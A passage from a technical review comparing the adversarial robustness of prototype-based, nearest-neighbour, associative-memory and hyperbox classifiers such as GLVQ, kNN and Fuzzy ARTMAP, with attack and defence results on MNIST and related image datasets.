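| Matrix LVQ, 49 per class | 93 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Against L2 attacks, GLVQ and tangent LVQ beat both networks by 16 to 27 points, despite lower clean accuracy. They also did best against L0 attacks that could change 12 pixels, where the adversarially trained network failed almost completely. That network was far ahead only against L-infinity attacks, the kind it had trained on. Saralajew and colleagues concluded that tangent LVQ matches the state of the art in robustness on MNIST, which is fair for L2 and L0 but not for L-infinity.

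An L-infinity budget of 0.3 is so large that it hides differences between the weaker models. It allows an L2 change of up to 8.4, while the median L2 change that fooled GLVQ was 2.1. The median L-infinity change that fooled each model was 0.19 for GLVQ and tangent LVQ, 0.12 for the plain network and 0.04 for matrix LVQ.

### Why matrix LVQ fails

Like GLVQ, matrix LVQ trains for a large hypothesis margin and has prototypes that a person can inspect. But it measures the distance between an input x and a prototype w as ‖Ω(x − w)‖, and it learns the matrix Ω along with the prototypes. The margin is therefore a distance in the transformed space, while the attacker's budget limits changes to the original pixels.

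Suppose the correct prototype is at (0,0), the wrong one is at (1,4), and the input lies exactly on the correct prototype. With straight-line distance, the boundary is half of √17, or about 2.06, away. If the second feature varies a lot within each class and the first hardly varies at all, training can improve accuracy by ignoring the second feature and magnifying the first, say by 10. The distances to the two prototypes are then 0 and 10, so the margin is 5, but the attacker only has to move the original first feature by 0.5 to reach the boundary. Ignoring the second feature causes the harm, because the attacker no longer has to change it, while the factor of 10 only changes the units.

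Saralajew and colleagues give a similar explanation. Without a penalty, matrix LVQ tends to collapse many dimensions. This helps it generalise to new digits but leaves directions in which a small change to the image causes a large change in the learned distance. A known penalty against collapse was too numerically unstable to use on MNIST. Tangent LVQ ignores only the 12 directions that run along each prototype's flat surface, and it weighs the rest equally. Moving the input by 1 changes its distance to a surface by at most 1, so the margin is still a valid guarantee.

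The same weakness appears in nearest-neighbour classifiers that use a learned distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, compared Euclidean distance with four standard methods for learning a distance. They computed exactly the smallest L2 change that causes a misclassification, so a weak attack cannot explain the results. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 96.7 percent with Euclidean distance and 96.8 percent with large margin nearest neighbour, one of the four methods. At an L2 radius of 1, accuracy fell to 72.6 percent with Euclidean distance and 0.1 percent with large margin nearest neighbour. The most robust of the four learned distances had 54.8 percent accuracy at that radius.

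Wang and colleagues then trained a distance to maximise how far the attacker has to move. For a stored example x⁺ of the correct class and another x⁻ of a wrong class, the smallest L2 change that brings the input closer to x⁻ is

(D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺)) / (2 ‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖)

Here M = ΩᵀΩ, and D is the squared learned distance. The denominator converts the gap back into the attacker's units. In the example above, the formula gives 100/(2 × 100) = 0.5. Training the distance this way gave 97.6 percent clean accuracy on MNIST and 77.8 percent at radius 1, both higher than with plain distance. A learned distance need not be fragile, but its training has to account for the attacker's norm.

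Even an ordinary learned distance can help when straight-line distance classifies clean inputs badly. On Splice, a dataset of DNA sequences, straight-line distance classified 68 percent of clean inputs correctly, while the best of the four standard learned distances classified 87 percent correctly. That learned distance also did better than straight-line distance at every attack size tested.

### More prototypes and blended digits

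With one prototype per class, GLVQ classified 83 percent of clean digits correctly, and 49 percent under attack at the L2 budget. With 128 per class, it reached 95 and 68 percent. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain under attack, because the share of correctly classified digits that stayed correct when attacked also rose, from 59 to 72 percent. A single prototype has to represent upright, slanted and crossed sevens, so some sevens are nearly as close to another digit's prototype as to their own. Additional prototypes capture this variation better. Tangent LVQ gained less, from 68 to 77 percent, probably because even one flat surface covers much of the variation.

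Storing more points does not always make a classifier more robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier that keeps all 60,000 training digits is less robust than GLVQ with 1,280 prototypes, because each unusual digit has its own region of the input space.

Many of the altered digits that fooled GLVQ and tangent LVQ looked like blends of two digits. To fool the models with few pixels, the pointwise attack had to add recognisable parts of other digits, such as the horizontal bar of a 2 or the closed ring of a 9. For GLVQ, this follows from the geometry. The attacker wants to increase the squared distance to the correct prototype w⁺ relative to the squared distance to the wrong prototype w⁻. The gradient of that difference with respect to the image is

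2(w⁻ − w⁺)

The most efficient L2 attack on a given pair of prototypes therefore adds some of the wrong prototype and removes some of the correct one. An ordinary network's gradient doesn't have this simple form, and the changes that fooled the plain network looked more like noise.

The blends suggest that GLVQ makes more humanlike mistakes on MNIST, because an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 is also hard for a person to classify. But the team judged the images by eye and did not ask people to label them. The direction of the change also does not determine its size, so if the boundary is close, the blend may be too faint to notice. The prototypes may not be proper images either, because training could push their pixel values outside the range from black to white. Preventing this reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

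### The same budgets under stronger attacks

Saralajew and colleagues used the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks, which probably affected the comparison. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had already tested a wider set of attacks with the same budgets. They transferred attacks from other models, estimated gradients numerically where a model had none, and ran the pointwise attack ten times. Their results are below, again as percentages.

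| Model | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

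Both teams downloaded the adversarially trained network from the same public repository, so differences in its accuracy reflect differences in the attacks. At the L2 budget, its accuracy was 52 percent in the later study and 35 percent in the earlier one. Gradient attacks alone would have made it look much more robust. In the later study, an iterative L2 attack left it with 94 percent accuracy, and only the boundary attack lowered this to 52 percent. Saralajew and colleagues suspected that the network masked its gradients.

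GLVQ's 68 percent is unlikely to fall much under stronger attacks, since Voráček and Hein's exact calculation for a similar GLVQ model gave 67.1 percent at a slightly larger L2 radius of 1.58. The default settings therefore probably overstated the networks' robustness more than GLVQ's, and GLVQ's L2 lead may be larger than the results show. The L0 results are less certain. The two plain networks, which were not identical, kept 73 and 19 percent, but running the pointwise attack ten times probably explains much of the gap. GLVQ's 79 percent and tangent LVQ's 85 percent could also drop.

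The row for rounded pixels shows a problem with MNIST itself. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each one to black or white removes most small changes. Rounding alone gave a plain network 64 percent accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The median successful change was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network. High L-infinity robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what digits look like, and weak evidence about robustness on other images, where intermediate shades matter.

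Schott and colleagues' analysis-by-synthesis model resembles tangent LVQ, but with curved surfaces instead of flat ones. It has a separate image generator for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each generator for the version of the digit that fits the image best, penalising unlikely versions, and chooses the digit with the best score. A person can compare the ten generated digits with the input, much as they would with prototypes.

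The objection about unequal clean accuracy doesn't apply here, because the model was right on 99 percent of clean digits and still kept 80 percent accuracy at the L2 budget. But each prediction involves a search that leaves an attacker without ordinary gradients, so the team designed an adaptive attack that moves the image step by step towards the best-fitting digit of another class. It left 85 percent accuracy, slightly more than the boundary attack's 83. The team's lower bound on robustness averaged 0.69 in L2, while the median successful attack was 2.3, and the true figure could lie anywhere in between. The model is slow, since it starts each generator's search by trying 8,000 random points. A preliminary version reached only 54 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

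### The shortest route to a wrong neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient, so early attacks relied on substitutes or rules of thumb. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) replaced the single nearest example with a weighted average in which closer examples count more, and ran FGSM on that smooth version. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) used a baseline called the "mean attack", which moves the input towards the average of another class.

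Other attacks moved the input straight towards the nearest example of another class, but this is usually not the shortest way to change the label. Suppose the input is at (0,0), the nearest example of the correct class is at (3,0) and the nearest example of a wrong class is at (0,4). Moving straight up towards the wrong-class example changes the label after a distance of 0.875. Moving up and to the left changes it after only 0.7, because the input also moves away from the correct-class example.

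With many stored examples, as with several prototypes per class, the best attack finds the point nearest to the input in any region that belongs to an example of another class. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) turns this search into one optimisation problem for each example of another class. MNIST has about 54,000 such examples for each input, but a quick lower bound rules out nearly all of them, leaving 2.5 problems on average.

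On 100 MNIST digits, the exact average L2 distance to a wrong label was 1.49. The changes found using the smooth substitute averaged 1.62, and those from the straight-line attack averaged 1.85. Those from the mean attack averaged 4.56, which would make the classifier appear three times as robust as it was.

Wang and colleagues also compared nearest neighbour with a small convolutional network at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. On MNIST, attacks raised the network's error to 81.7 percent, while the exact robust error of nearest neighbour was 27.1 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes instead of digits, the figures were 81.9 and 78.3 percent, so nearest neighbour lost most of its advantage. It also misclassified 23.5 percent of the unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 9.4 percent for the network. The team expected nearest neighbour to do so badly on unaltered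 CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs that a comparison would mean little.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) extended the same idea to votes among neighbours and to trees. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box-shaped region with one label, so the attack looks for the nearest box with a different label. This search is exact and fast for a single tree or a single nearest neighbour. For a vote among k neighbours, each possible set of k examples has its own region, and the number of sets soon becomes too large to search. The approximate attack therefore searches only the regions that contain the 50 nearest training examples of other classes. It uses a similar approximation for random forests, but a general black-box attack found smaller changes there on several datasets.

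### Removing training examples that lie too close together

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called adversarial pruning, which removes as few training examples as possible so that any two with different labels are at least 2r apart. Every remaining example then has a margin of at least r around it. The method links each pair of differently labelled examples that are less than 2r apart, then looks for the smallest set of examples whose removal breaks every link. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set efficiently. With three or more, finding it is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

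The team tested nine two-class datasets, most of them tabular, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the single-nearest-neighbour classifier on six of them. The distances are average L-infinity changes over 100 correctly classified inputs. The "straight-line" attack moves an input towards the nearest example of the other class.

| Dataset | Straight-line attack | Exact attack | Exact attack after pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
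|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.442 | 0.151 | 0.249 | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| Breast cancer | 0.223 | 0.137 | 0.193 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Forest cover | 0.130 | 0.066 | 0.289 | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.164 | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| Fourclass (synthetic) | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.278 | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.097 | 97.5% | 96.5% |

Before pruning, nearest neighbour was fragile on some of the tabular data. On the diabetes dataset, changing each measurement by an average of 3.5 percent of its range was enough to alter the label. The MNIST row is harder to interpret because the attack changes 25 summary features computed from the pixels, not the pixels themselves.

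Pruning increased the distance on all nine datasets, but some of the largest gains are misleading. With r set to 0.3, two examples with different labels had to differ by at least 0.6 of the range in some feature. On the diabetes data, this removed a third of the training set and made the classifier 4.7 times as robust, with 66.0 percent clean accuracy. In another experiment on the same data, stronger pruning produced a three-neighbour classifier that gave every patient the same label, and it also scored 66.0 percent. The first classifier was thus no more accurate than a constant answer, which no attack can change. On breast cancer and Australian credit, the gains were smaller, but accuracy did not fall.

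Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's earlier pruning method had been tested only against weaker attacks, such as the straight-line attack. It also improved robustness against the exact attack, by factors of 1.05 to 4.69, but the newer method matched or beat it on every dataset. Adversarial training made nearest neighbour less robust on eight of the nine datasets. It adds altered examples with their original labels, which probably fills the gap between the classes with points from both sides, whereas pruning widens the gap.

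In theory, adversarial pruning aims for the classifier most likely to be both correct and stable within a distance r. This can differ from the most accurate classifier, whose boundary may pass through an area with many data points. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved guarantees for pruned nearest neighbours as the training set grows without limit.

### Votes among several neighbours

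Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, designed a faster attack for votes among k neighbours. It selects a few "guide" examples gᵢ, half from a nearby wrong class and half from the correct class, and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

Σ max( wᵢ(‖gᵢ − x′‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 ) + c‖x′ − x‖²

The weight wᵢ is 1 for guides from the wrong class and −1 for guides from the correct class. The threshold η is the distance from x′ to its k-th nearest neighbour. The sum is smallest when the wrong-class guides are inside that distance and the correct-class guides are outside it, so that the wrong class wins the vote. The small constant Δ avoids ties, and the last term keeps the change to the input small. The attack updates the guides and the threshold as the input moves, because its neighbours change. It also tries several starting points,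 including training examples from wrong classes.

On a small test with the digits 3 and 5 and a single neighbour, the attack took 5 minutes and found changes 11 percent larger than the exact minimum, which took 30 hours to compute. With five neighbours, the attack again took 5 minutes and its changes averaged 3.09 in size, while the approximate method of Yang and colleagues took 44 hours and averaged 3.25. *AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) obtains a gradient in another way, by training a small network to imitate the neighbours' vote.

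On the full MNIST dataset, the stronger attack reversed the robustness ranking of a five-neighbour vote and an adversarially trained network. It fooled the vote on every digit with an average L2 change of 2.19, compared with 2.83 for the network. An older gradient attack had needed an average change of 3.32 to fool the vote and failed on 3 percent of digits, which made the vote look more robust than the network. This is one of the fairer comparisons because the two models had almost equal clean accuracy, 96.7 and 96.5 percent. The vote was still more robust than a plain network, for which the average change was 1.40.

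The vote's advantage disappeared when it used a network's internal features instead of pixels. Three such hybrids with an ordinary encoder had average distances of 1.26 to 1.75. With an adversarially trained encoder they reached 2.30 to 2.46, still less than the adversarially trained network alone. (One of them, Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, also produces a score meant for detecting attacks.)

It is hard to say how much robustness the vote itself adds. For telling 0s from 8s, the best attack Wang and colleagues found needed an average L2 change of 2.49 with one neighbour and 3.79 with nine, but their proved lower bound on the change needed stayed at about 2.2 throughout. A larger vote may be more robust, as the theory for very large k suggests, but it also makes the smallest successful change harder to find.

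### Radial basis networks and associative memories

The radial basis function network of Goodfellow and colleagues had very low confidence in its mistakes because each of its units responds only to inputs near one centre. This also makes the network generalise badly, because a shifted or rotated digit may be far from every centre. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) built deeper versions that reject inputs that are too far from every class. These networks resisted several attacks with a small loss of accuracy, and relatively few adversarial examples transferred between them and ordinary convolutional networks.

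Dense associative memory lets researchers vary how prototype-like a model is. The model stores learned patterns, called memories, and weights each one by its overlap with the image raised to a power n. With n = 2, a memory that matches 10 percent better than another counts 1.21 times as much, so each decision draws on many memories. With n = 30, it counts about 17 times as much, so the few best matches dominate.

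Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained four dense associative memory models on MNIST, each with 2,000 memories. At low powers, most memories were fragments useful for several digits. At high powers, most looked like whole digits. The error on clean images was between 1.4 and 1.8 percent for all four models.

They then changed test digits until each model scored two labels equally. For n = 2 the result looked like the original with some specks, and for n = 30 it looked like two digits merged, much like GLVQ's blends. The n = 30 model correctly classified 97 percent of the images that had been altered just enough to fool the n = 2 and n = 3 models. The n = 2 model also classified certain meaningless speckled images as digits with 98.5 percent confidence, while the models with n = 20 and n = 30 gave them about 10 percent, which is chance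 level for ten classes.

The paper's title claims more than this. Transferred images are a weaker test than white-box attacks, especially when the attacker's model works so differently from the target. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) notes that the high-power models were still vulnerable to adversarial examples built on those same models. Krotov and Hopfield did not report how much the images had to be changed in those attacks, so their results cannot show whether the n = 30 model has a larger L2 or L-infinity margin than an ordinary network. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the robustness claims empirically unsupported, which is reasonable for white-box attacks but too harsh for transferred ones.

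*Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) does calculate how much tampering a memory can withstand, but for recovering a stored pattern, not for classifying an image. An adversary repeatedly flips some of the correct neurons while the network tries to restore the pattern. The predicted limit on the share of neurons flipped in each round is

ρ* = ½(γ − n(n − 1)α)

Here γ is the initial overlap with the correct pattern and α is the load on the memory. With an overlap of 0.6 and a nearly empty memory, the attacker would have to flip about 30 percent of the neurons in each round. A classifier can fail under a much weaker attack, because the attacker only has to push the image across the nearest decision boundary.

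## Attack experiments on hyperbox categories

A nearest-prototype classifier measures how far an input is from a set of points. A hyperbox classifier uses boxes instead, so an input can lie inside a category as well as near one. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) attacked Fuzzy ARTMAP, a hyperbox classifier from the early 1990s that learns from a stream of data, using each example once and then discarding it. There are hardly any other published attacks on hyperbox classifiers.

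### How Fuzzy ARTMAP labels an input

Fuzzy ARTMAP works with features scaled from 0 to 1. It first appends to the input x the complement of every feature, a step called complement coding:

I = (x, 1 − x)

With n features, the 2n numbers in I always add up to n, so a bright image has the same total as a dark one. Each category stores a weight vector w in the same format. The first half holds the lower limits of its box, and the second half holds 1 minus the upper limits. The system then gives each category a choice score:

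T = |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|)

The symbol ∧ means taking the smaller number of each pair, the bars mean summing the result, and α is a small positive constant. Only the category with the highest score determines the label.

The choice score is easier to understand as a distance. Let s be the size of the box, meaning the sum of its side lengths, and let D be the L1 distance from the input to the box, which is zero inside it. Then |w| equals n − s and |I ∧ w| equals n − s − D. If α is negligible,

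T ≈ 1 − D / (n − s)

Every box that contains the input scores almost exactly 1. When the input is outside a box, that box's score falls with distance, and falls faster for large boxes than for small ones. When several boxes contain the input, α biases the choice towards the smallest.

A second score, the match score, is |I ∧ w| / n. It is higher the smaller the box would be after stretching to include the input. If the winning category's match score is below a threshold called the vigilance, the system rejects that category and tries the one with the next-highest choice score.

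### An input between two boxes

Suppose there are two features, α is 0.001, the vigilance is 0.75 and the input is (0.3, 0.4). Its complement-coded form is (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6).

| | Class-1 box | Class-2 box |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the first feature | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Range of the second feature | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Weights w | (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5) |
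| Smaller of each pair, I ∧ w | (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5) |
| Choice score | 1.6/1.601 = 0.9994 | 1.6/1.801 = 0.8884 |
| Match score | 1.6/2 = 0.8 | 1.6/2 = 0.8 |

The input lies inside the class-1 box, and the system labels it class 1. The match scores are equal, so they don't affect which class the system chooses.

Suppose an attacker raises only the first feature, x₁. Until x₁ reaches 0.4, the input stays in the class-1 box, so the class-1 choice score stays the same while the class-2 score rises. Beyond 0.4, the class-1 score is (2 − x₁)/1.601 and the class-2 score is (x₁ + 1.3)/1.801. The scores are equal at about x₁ = 0.447, so the label flips after a change of 0.147. An attacker who raises both features needs to change each by only 0.144.

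At x₁ = 0.447, the input is still closer to the class-1 box (0.047 away) than to the class-2 box (0.053 away). The label flips before the midpoint between the boxes because the class-1 box is larger, so its score falls faster. The altered input has a match score of 0.87 with its new box, higher than the original's 0.8, so a successful attack does not always lower the match score.

The hypothesis-margin argument also applies to Fuzzy ARTMAP. An input change of L1 size r alters each box's distance by at most r and its choice score by at most r/(α + |w|). In the example, this guarantees that the label stays the same under any L1 change below 0.094. The guarantee would usually be tiny when converted to L-infinity for an attack on MNIST, as it was for GLVQ's L2 margins. Cairns and colleagues compute no certificates and describe certified robustness for these models as largely unexplored.

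### How the boxes grow

In its fast-learning form, Fuzzy ARTMAP replaces the chosen category's weights with I ∧ w, which stretches the box just enough to include the new example and never shrinks it. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991) proved in *Fuzzy ART* that vigilance limits this growth, so a box's side lengths can add up to at most n × (1 − vigilance). In their simulation with random points in a unit square and a vigilance of 0.4, eight overlapping rectangles eventually covered the whole square. At very high vigilance, each box holds only one example or a few very similar ones.

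Carpenter and colleagues' Fuzzy ART groups examples without using labels. Fuzzy ARTMAP adds a table, the map field, that assigns each category to one class. During training, if the chosen category belongs to the wrong class, a rule called match tracking raises the vigilance just enough to reject it. The search then continues until it finds a category of the right class that fits well enough. If there is none, the system creates a new category whose box is a single point.

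Suppose a class-2 training example arrives at (0.25, 0.35), inside the class-1 box. The class-1 box wins with a match score of 0.8, so match tracking raises the vigilance to just above 0.8. The existing class-2 box fails with a match score of 0.75, so the example gets its own point box. The system now labels this exact example correctly. But the class-1 box scores 0.9994 at every point it contains, so the point box wins only within an L1 distance of about 0.00025 of the example.

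These exceptions are therefore extremely fragile, but they have almost no effect on how the class-1 inputs around them are classified, whereas a mislabelled example in a nearest-neighbour classifier also affects its neighbours. High vigilance makes such exceptions rarer because it keeps boxes small, and small boxes seldom contain examples of another class.

### A gradient for a winner-takes-all choice

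Fuzzy ARTMAP's label, like a nearest-neighbour classifier's, gives PGD no gradient to follow, because a tiny change in the input almost never changes which category wins. Using the winning category's score as the loss does not solve this. In the example, the class-1 score is flat until the first feature reaches 0.4, so PGD starts with no gradient.

Cairns and colleagues' attack, WB-Softmax, takes all the categories into account. It turns the choice scores into probabilities and adds up the probabilities of the categories that belong to each class c:

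p(c) = Σ over categories j of class c of exp(Tⱼ/τ) / Σ over all categories k of exp(Tₖ/τ)

The loss is −log p(y), where y is the correct class. Increasing this loss moves the input away from boxes of the correct class and towards boxes of other classes. Summing lets the attack work against several boxes of the correct class at once. The attack uses the smooth formula only to find a direction, and it still has to fool the original winner-takes-all model.

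The temperature τ controls how much weight lower-scoring categories get. In the example, class 2 starts with a probability of only about 0.000015 at τ = 0.01. That is enough because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which correctly shows that the first feature should increase. At τ = 0.1, a category whose score is 0.1 below the leader's still has 37 percent of the leader's weight, so with tens of thousands of categories, many irrelevant boxes would influence the direction. On USPS, a set of small handwritten digits, Cairns and colleagues found that the attack fooled the classifier on 93.8 percent of images at a budget of 0.20 with τ = 0.01, but only 54.1 percent with τ = 0.1.

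### Attacks on undefended models

The team trained Fuzzy ARTMAP on four greyscale image datasets. USPS has 7,291 training digits of 16 by 16 pixels. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and EMNIST-Letters have images of 28 by 28 pixels, and EMNIST-Letters has 124,800 training images of handwritten letters in 26 classes. PGD took 20 steps from a random starting point, using the WB-Softmax loss. To limit computation, the team attacked 1,000 test images per dataset, all of which the model had classified correctly.

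The experiments compared WB-Softmax with three attacks that need no access to the model's weights. The first transferred adversarial examples from an ordinary small convolutional network. The second transferred them from a convolutional network trained with a penalty on large gradients, which makes attacks transfer better. The third, Square, is a random search that tried up to 5,000 changes on each image. The table shows the percentage of images that each attack fooled at an L-infinity budget of 0.35.

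| Attack | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Softmax | 100 | 89 | 100 | 96 |
| Transfer, ordinary network | 97 | 18 | 41 | 12 |
| Transfer, penalised network | 98 | 19 | 84 | 26 |
| Square | 64 | 28 | 61 | 80 |

Fuzzy ARTMAP's apparent robustness depended heavily on the attack. On EMNIST-Letters, the ordinary transfer attack succeeded on 12 percent of attempts and WB-Softmax on 96 percent. The number of attack steps also mattered. In a separate set of USPS runs, the undefended model's accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, was 72.0 percent under one-step FGSM and 18.6 percent under 20-step PGD.

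A budget of 0.35 is very large, because it lets the attacker change every pixel by more than a third of the range from black to white. The high success rates therefore do not show that imperceptible changes fool the model. At a budget of 0.30, the undefended model correctly classified 31.7 percent of the attacked images from MNIST, but only 0.5 percent from USPS, 0.9 percent from Fashion-MNIST and 12.2 percent from EMNIST-Letters. Nearest neighbour also did much worse on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST.

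Fuzzy ARTMAP's accuracy on MNIST under attack falls to about 30 percent when the digits it misclassified before any attack are included. Nearest neighbour and GLVQ had lower accuracy at the same budget in earlier studies, but those studies used different attacks. A stronger attack might lower Fuzzy ARTMAP's accuracy further, since WB-Softmax resembles the smooth substitute that failed to find the smallest adversarial changes for nearest neighbours.

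Cairns and colleagues tested for gradient masking by checking that PGD did at least as well as FGSM, that the white-box attack did at least as well as transfer attacks, that the smooth loss gave a stronger attack than the hard choice, and that accuracy fell smoothly as the perturbation budget grew. All four checks passed on every dataset. These results make a badly broken attack unlikely, but they do not establish that the attack finds the smallest successful perturbation.

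### More vigilance, more boxes

Higher vigilance made Fuzzy ARTMAP more robust under both white-box and transfer attacks. Cairns and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.9 and used 0.9 for the main experiments, including the results above. Values below 0.5 gave poor accuracy even on unaltered images.

The choice score may explain this. On MNIST, a box's average side length can reach 0.5 at a vigilance of 0.5, but only 0.1 at 0.9. A large box can contain images quite unlike the ones it learned from, so it is more likely to overlap boxes of other classes. The score also falls faster outside a large box, and a box of the largest allowed size loses 1.8 times as much score per unit of distance at a vigilance of 0.5 as at 0.9.

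High vigilance makes the model much harder to read. At 0.9, Fuzzy ARTMAP stored about 56,000 categories for MNIST's 60,000 training images, so most boxes must have held a single image. Such a model is close to a nearest-neighbour classifier with L1 distance, because when every box is a single point, the closest point gets the highest choice score. A person can still look at the winning box, but 56,000 boxes with 784 ranges each are too many to read as a set of rules.

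Hyperbox models often have too many boxes. Khuat, Ruta and Gabrys (2019) note in their survey, *Hyperbox based machine learning algorithms*, that researchers often add a decision tree or another method to extract a short set of rules. On simpler data, hyperbox models can be compact. One system in the survey used three boxes to judge whether a power plant's condenser was transferring heat efficiently, and it was right 94.82 percent of the time. The Fuzzy ARTMAP experiments used only images, so they do not show how robust such a small model would be.

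### Adversarial training on a stream

Adversarial training normally takes many passes over the data, which Fuzzy ARTMAP is designed to avoid. Cairns and colleagues therefore compared several ways of adding altered images during learning.

In offline training, the model first learns all the clean images. The team then attacks this fixed model and teaches it the altered images with their correct labels. In online training, the model learns one clean image, the team attacks the model in its current state, and the model immediately learns the altered image. Either version can be selective, so that of the altered images, the model learns only those it misclassifies.

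Two-stage selective training is online and increases the difficulty, using budgets from 0.05 to 0.15 in the first stage and from 0.15 to 0.35 in the second.

The table gives the average accuracy over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 under WB-Softmax, again counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

| Training | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
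|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 21.7 | 61.5 | 24.4 | 37.1 |
| Offline | 12.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Online | 25.9 | 51.2 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| Offline, selective | 25.4 | 53.6 | 35.1 | 27.2 |
| Online, selective | 24.7 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| Two-stage selective | 28.2 | 64.5 | 41.3 | 39.8 |

Offline training on all the altered images made the model much less robust on every dataset. But under transfer attacks from the ordinary network, it looked like the best defence on two datasets, raising average accuracy from 48.4 to 63.8 percent on USPS and from 79.8 to 82.1 percent on Fashion-MNIST. *Robustness of Fuzzy ARTMAP to Adversarial Attacks and Progressive Adversarial Training* (2026), a poster on an earlier version of the work with three datasets, had already reported that robustness collapsed after offline training.

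Cairns and colleagues attribute the difference to changing boundaries. The altered images were made to fool the model as it was after clean training, but learning them adds boxes and moves the boundaries. The new boxes may protect against the old changes, some of which resemble transferred ones, but a fresh attack on the final model finds other changes that fool it.

This explains why the training fails to help, but not fully why it does harm. Adversarial training also tended to harm nearest-neighbour classifiers, and part of the reason may be the same here, since boxes for altered images fill the gap between the classes. Selective training, which adds fewer such boxes, did much better than learning every altered image offline. But on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters, even selective training was less robust than clean training unless it used the two stages.

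Two-stage selective training had the best average accuracy on all four datasets. It improved on clean training by 16.9 points on Fashion-MNIST, 6.5 on USPS and about 3 on each of the others. It helped more at large budgets. At a budget of 0.30, accuracy rose from 31.7 to 45.8 percent on MNIST and from 0.9 to 23.0 percent on Fashion-MNIST. On USPS, it reached only 5.4 percent at that budget, while ordinary online training reached 10.6 percent.

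Where the new boxes went mattered more than the number of categories. On MNIST, offline training produced 103,000 categories and an average accuracy of 14.8 percent, while clean training produced 56,000 categories and 61.5 percent. Two-stage selective training, the most robust, produced 89,000 categories. On USPS and EMNIST-Letters, however, the two-stage models had the most categories, so having fewer categories does not explain the results either. A rule that limits the overlap between boxes of different classes performed no better than ordinary online training.

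Training with stronger attacks also took longer and did not always improve accuracy. In one comparison on USPS, clean training took 7.4 seconds and gave an average accuracy of 18.6 percent. Selective training with 5-step PGD took 34.1 seconds and gave 17.5 percent, while 20-step PGD took 78.9 seconds and gave 22.1 percent.

Counting only images that the models classified correctly before the attack raises the figures but hardly affects the comparison between training methods, because their clean accuracies were within about two points of each other on each dataset. Including the initial mistakes lowers the two-stage model's result from 45.8 to 43.3 percent on MNIST and from 23.0 to 19.0 percent on Fashion-MNIST. A more serious weakness is that the team checked for gradient masking only on undefended models. The team also trained the defended models on the same kind of attack that it later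 used to test them, so a different adaptive attack could reduce the gains.

The experiments cannot show whether boxes are more robust than a deep network, because the team used convolutional networks only to produce transfer attacks and never attacked them under the same white-box protocol. In other studies, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept about twice as much accuracy at a budget of 0.3 as the best Fuzzy ARTMAP model, but it did not have to learn in a single pass. Cairns and colleagues did not test their defences on colour photographs.

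### Fuzzy min-max networks

The other main family of hyperbox classifiers, fuzzy min-max networks, also dates from the early 1990s. To learn a training example, the network expands a box of the same class to include it, unless the box would become too large. If the expanded box overlaps a box of another class, the original method shrinks both until the overlap is gone. Some later versions keep the overlap and use special boxes to classify points in it.

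The way these networks score an input could affect their robustness considerably. In the general fuzzy min-max network, which *Operational Decision Support in the Presence of Uncertainties* (2017) applies to monitoring water networks, the score depends on the feature that lies farthest outside the box's range. If D∞ is that largest violation and γ sets how quickly the score falls, then

score = max(0, 1 − γ · D∞)

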